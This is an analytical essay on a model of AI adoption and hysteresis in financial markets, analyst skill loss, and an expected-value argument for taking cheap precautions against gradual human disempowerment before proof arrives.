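A model can make a broad claim easier to test by identifying what the claim depends on. *Artificial Intelligence and Systemic Risk* (Meng and Chen, 2026) does this for financial markets. In its model, investment firms choose between AI and human judgement, and AI becomes more attractive as more firms use it. One reason is that AI forecasts influence prices and so partly fulfil themselves. Another is career pressure, because a manager who differs from everyone else and does badly may be fired. As that pressure gradually rises, AI use can jump from a low level to a high one.

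Meng and Chen then assume that human analysts lose skill while they rely on AI. This makes human judgement less valuable, so firms return to it only when career pressure falls below the level at which they abandoned it. They claim that without skill loss the two switching points would be the same, so there would be no hysteresis.

That claim seems too strong, because their model can have two stable levels of AI use at the same pressure even when skill is fixed. In a simplified version, the share of firms using AI, φ, settles where:

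φ = 1/(1 + exp(−8(φ + c − v)))

Here c is career pressure and v is the value of human judgement. If v stays at 1, AI use jumps up when c reaches 0.63 and falls back only when c drops to 0.37. If skill loss lowers v to 0.8 while AI use is high, AI use falls back only when c drops to 0.17. Skill loss therefore widens the hysteresis here but doesn't create it. Without skill loss, the two points would coincide only if something else, such as an agreement among firms to switch together, determined which state they chose.

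The model is still useful because researchers can measure how much skill analysts lose and how fast they regain it. Meng and Chen say that the loss of skill remains unproven, since analysts may have decided to pay less attention while AI does the work. They suggest measuring how quickly human forecasts become accurate again after analysts unexpectedly lose access to AI. Accuracy should return quickly if analysts had only been paying less attention, and slowly if they had lost skill. To test for hysteresis as well, researchers would need data from a period of falling career pressure, ideally with retraining at some of the firms.

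Meng and Chen's market data can't settle the tipping claim, because they record a rise in AI use but no reversal. Filings from US investment managers show that portfolios became more alike, with average similarity rising from 0.089 before late 2016 to 0.100 afterwards, on a scale where 1 means identical. Mentions of AI in company filings increased over the same years. Meng and Chen recognise that adopters may differ from other firms, and try to correct for this using pre-2016 differences between the firms' portfolios. In their simulations, the move toward AI took about 8 years and the return more than 15, so the change was slow to reverse but not permanent.

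### Acting before proof

An ecologist can find one pond's threshold by letting it turn turbid, but it would be wrong to test a civilization that way. People who want early action argue that conclusive evidence of permanent disempowerment might not arrive until after it had happened. Kulveit and colleagues add that people might not recognise some of the harm in advance.

The opposing worry is that an untested threshold can justify almost anything. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) proposes a "reversibility threshold" beyond which normal institutions could no longer rebuild human expertise, but leaves its location as a research question, so a regulator who needs to set a limit has no number to use. The same paper warns that official channels for contesting AI decisions could make further delegation look legitimate, so a measure meant to protect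 human influence might reduce it. In Meng and Chen's simulations, limiting how far firms could rely on AI reduced price swings by 26%, while a rule that slowed trading made the market less stable.

The costs of the two possible mistakes can be set out in a simple rule. If p is the probability that the danger is real, B the harm that a measure would then prevent, and C its cost, acting is worthwhile when:

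p × B > C

If B is 50 and C is 1, a probability above 2% is enough to justify acting, because acting on a false alarm loses 1 while ignoring a correct warning loses a net 49. If C is 20 instead, the probability has to exceed 40%. Raising B lowers this threshold but does not raise p. Someone can therefore support a precaution and still think the claim behind it is probably false.

Waiting for evidence also reduces the benefit of acting. Suppose p is 10%, B is 50, and a decisive test would take long enough to halve that benefit. A measure that costs 1 has an expected net benefit of 4 if we act now and 2.4 if we wait for the test, so acting now is better. For a measure that costs 4, the figures are 1 and 2.1, so waiting is better. If no decisive test could arrive in time, waiting would be worth nothing, and even the second measure would be worth taking now.

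These figures are only as reliable as the estimate of p, and when B is enormous, even a tiny, invented probability can look decisive. C must also include any lasting damage the precaution causes. For example, Kulveit and colleagues note that a state that controls culture to protect people from AI could escape democratic control.

Cheap measures that also produce evidence are the easiest to defend. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking AI's share of GDP and the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, told CBS News that measurement isn't enough and that companies should require people to take part at certain points. Park and colleagues recommend regular practice without AI, and cite the US aviation regulator's advice that pilots do more manual flying. Meng and Chen propose quarterly drills for financial firms.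 Firms that recorded how well their staff did in each drill would also collect some of the missing data on how fast people lose and regain their skills.
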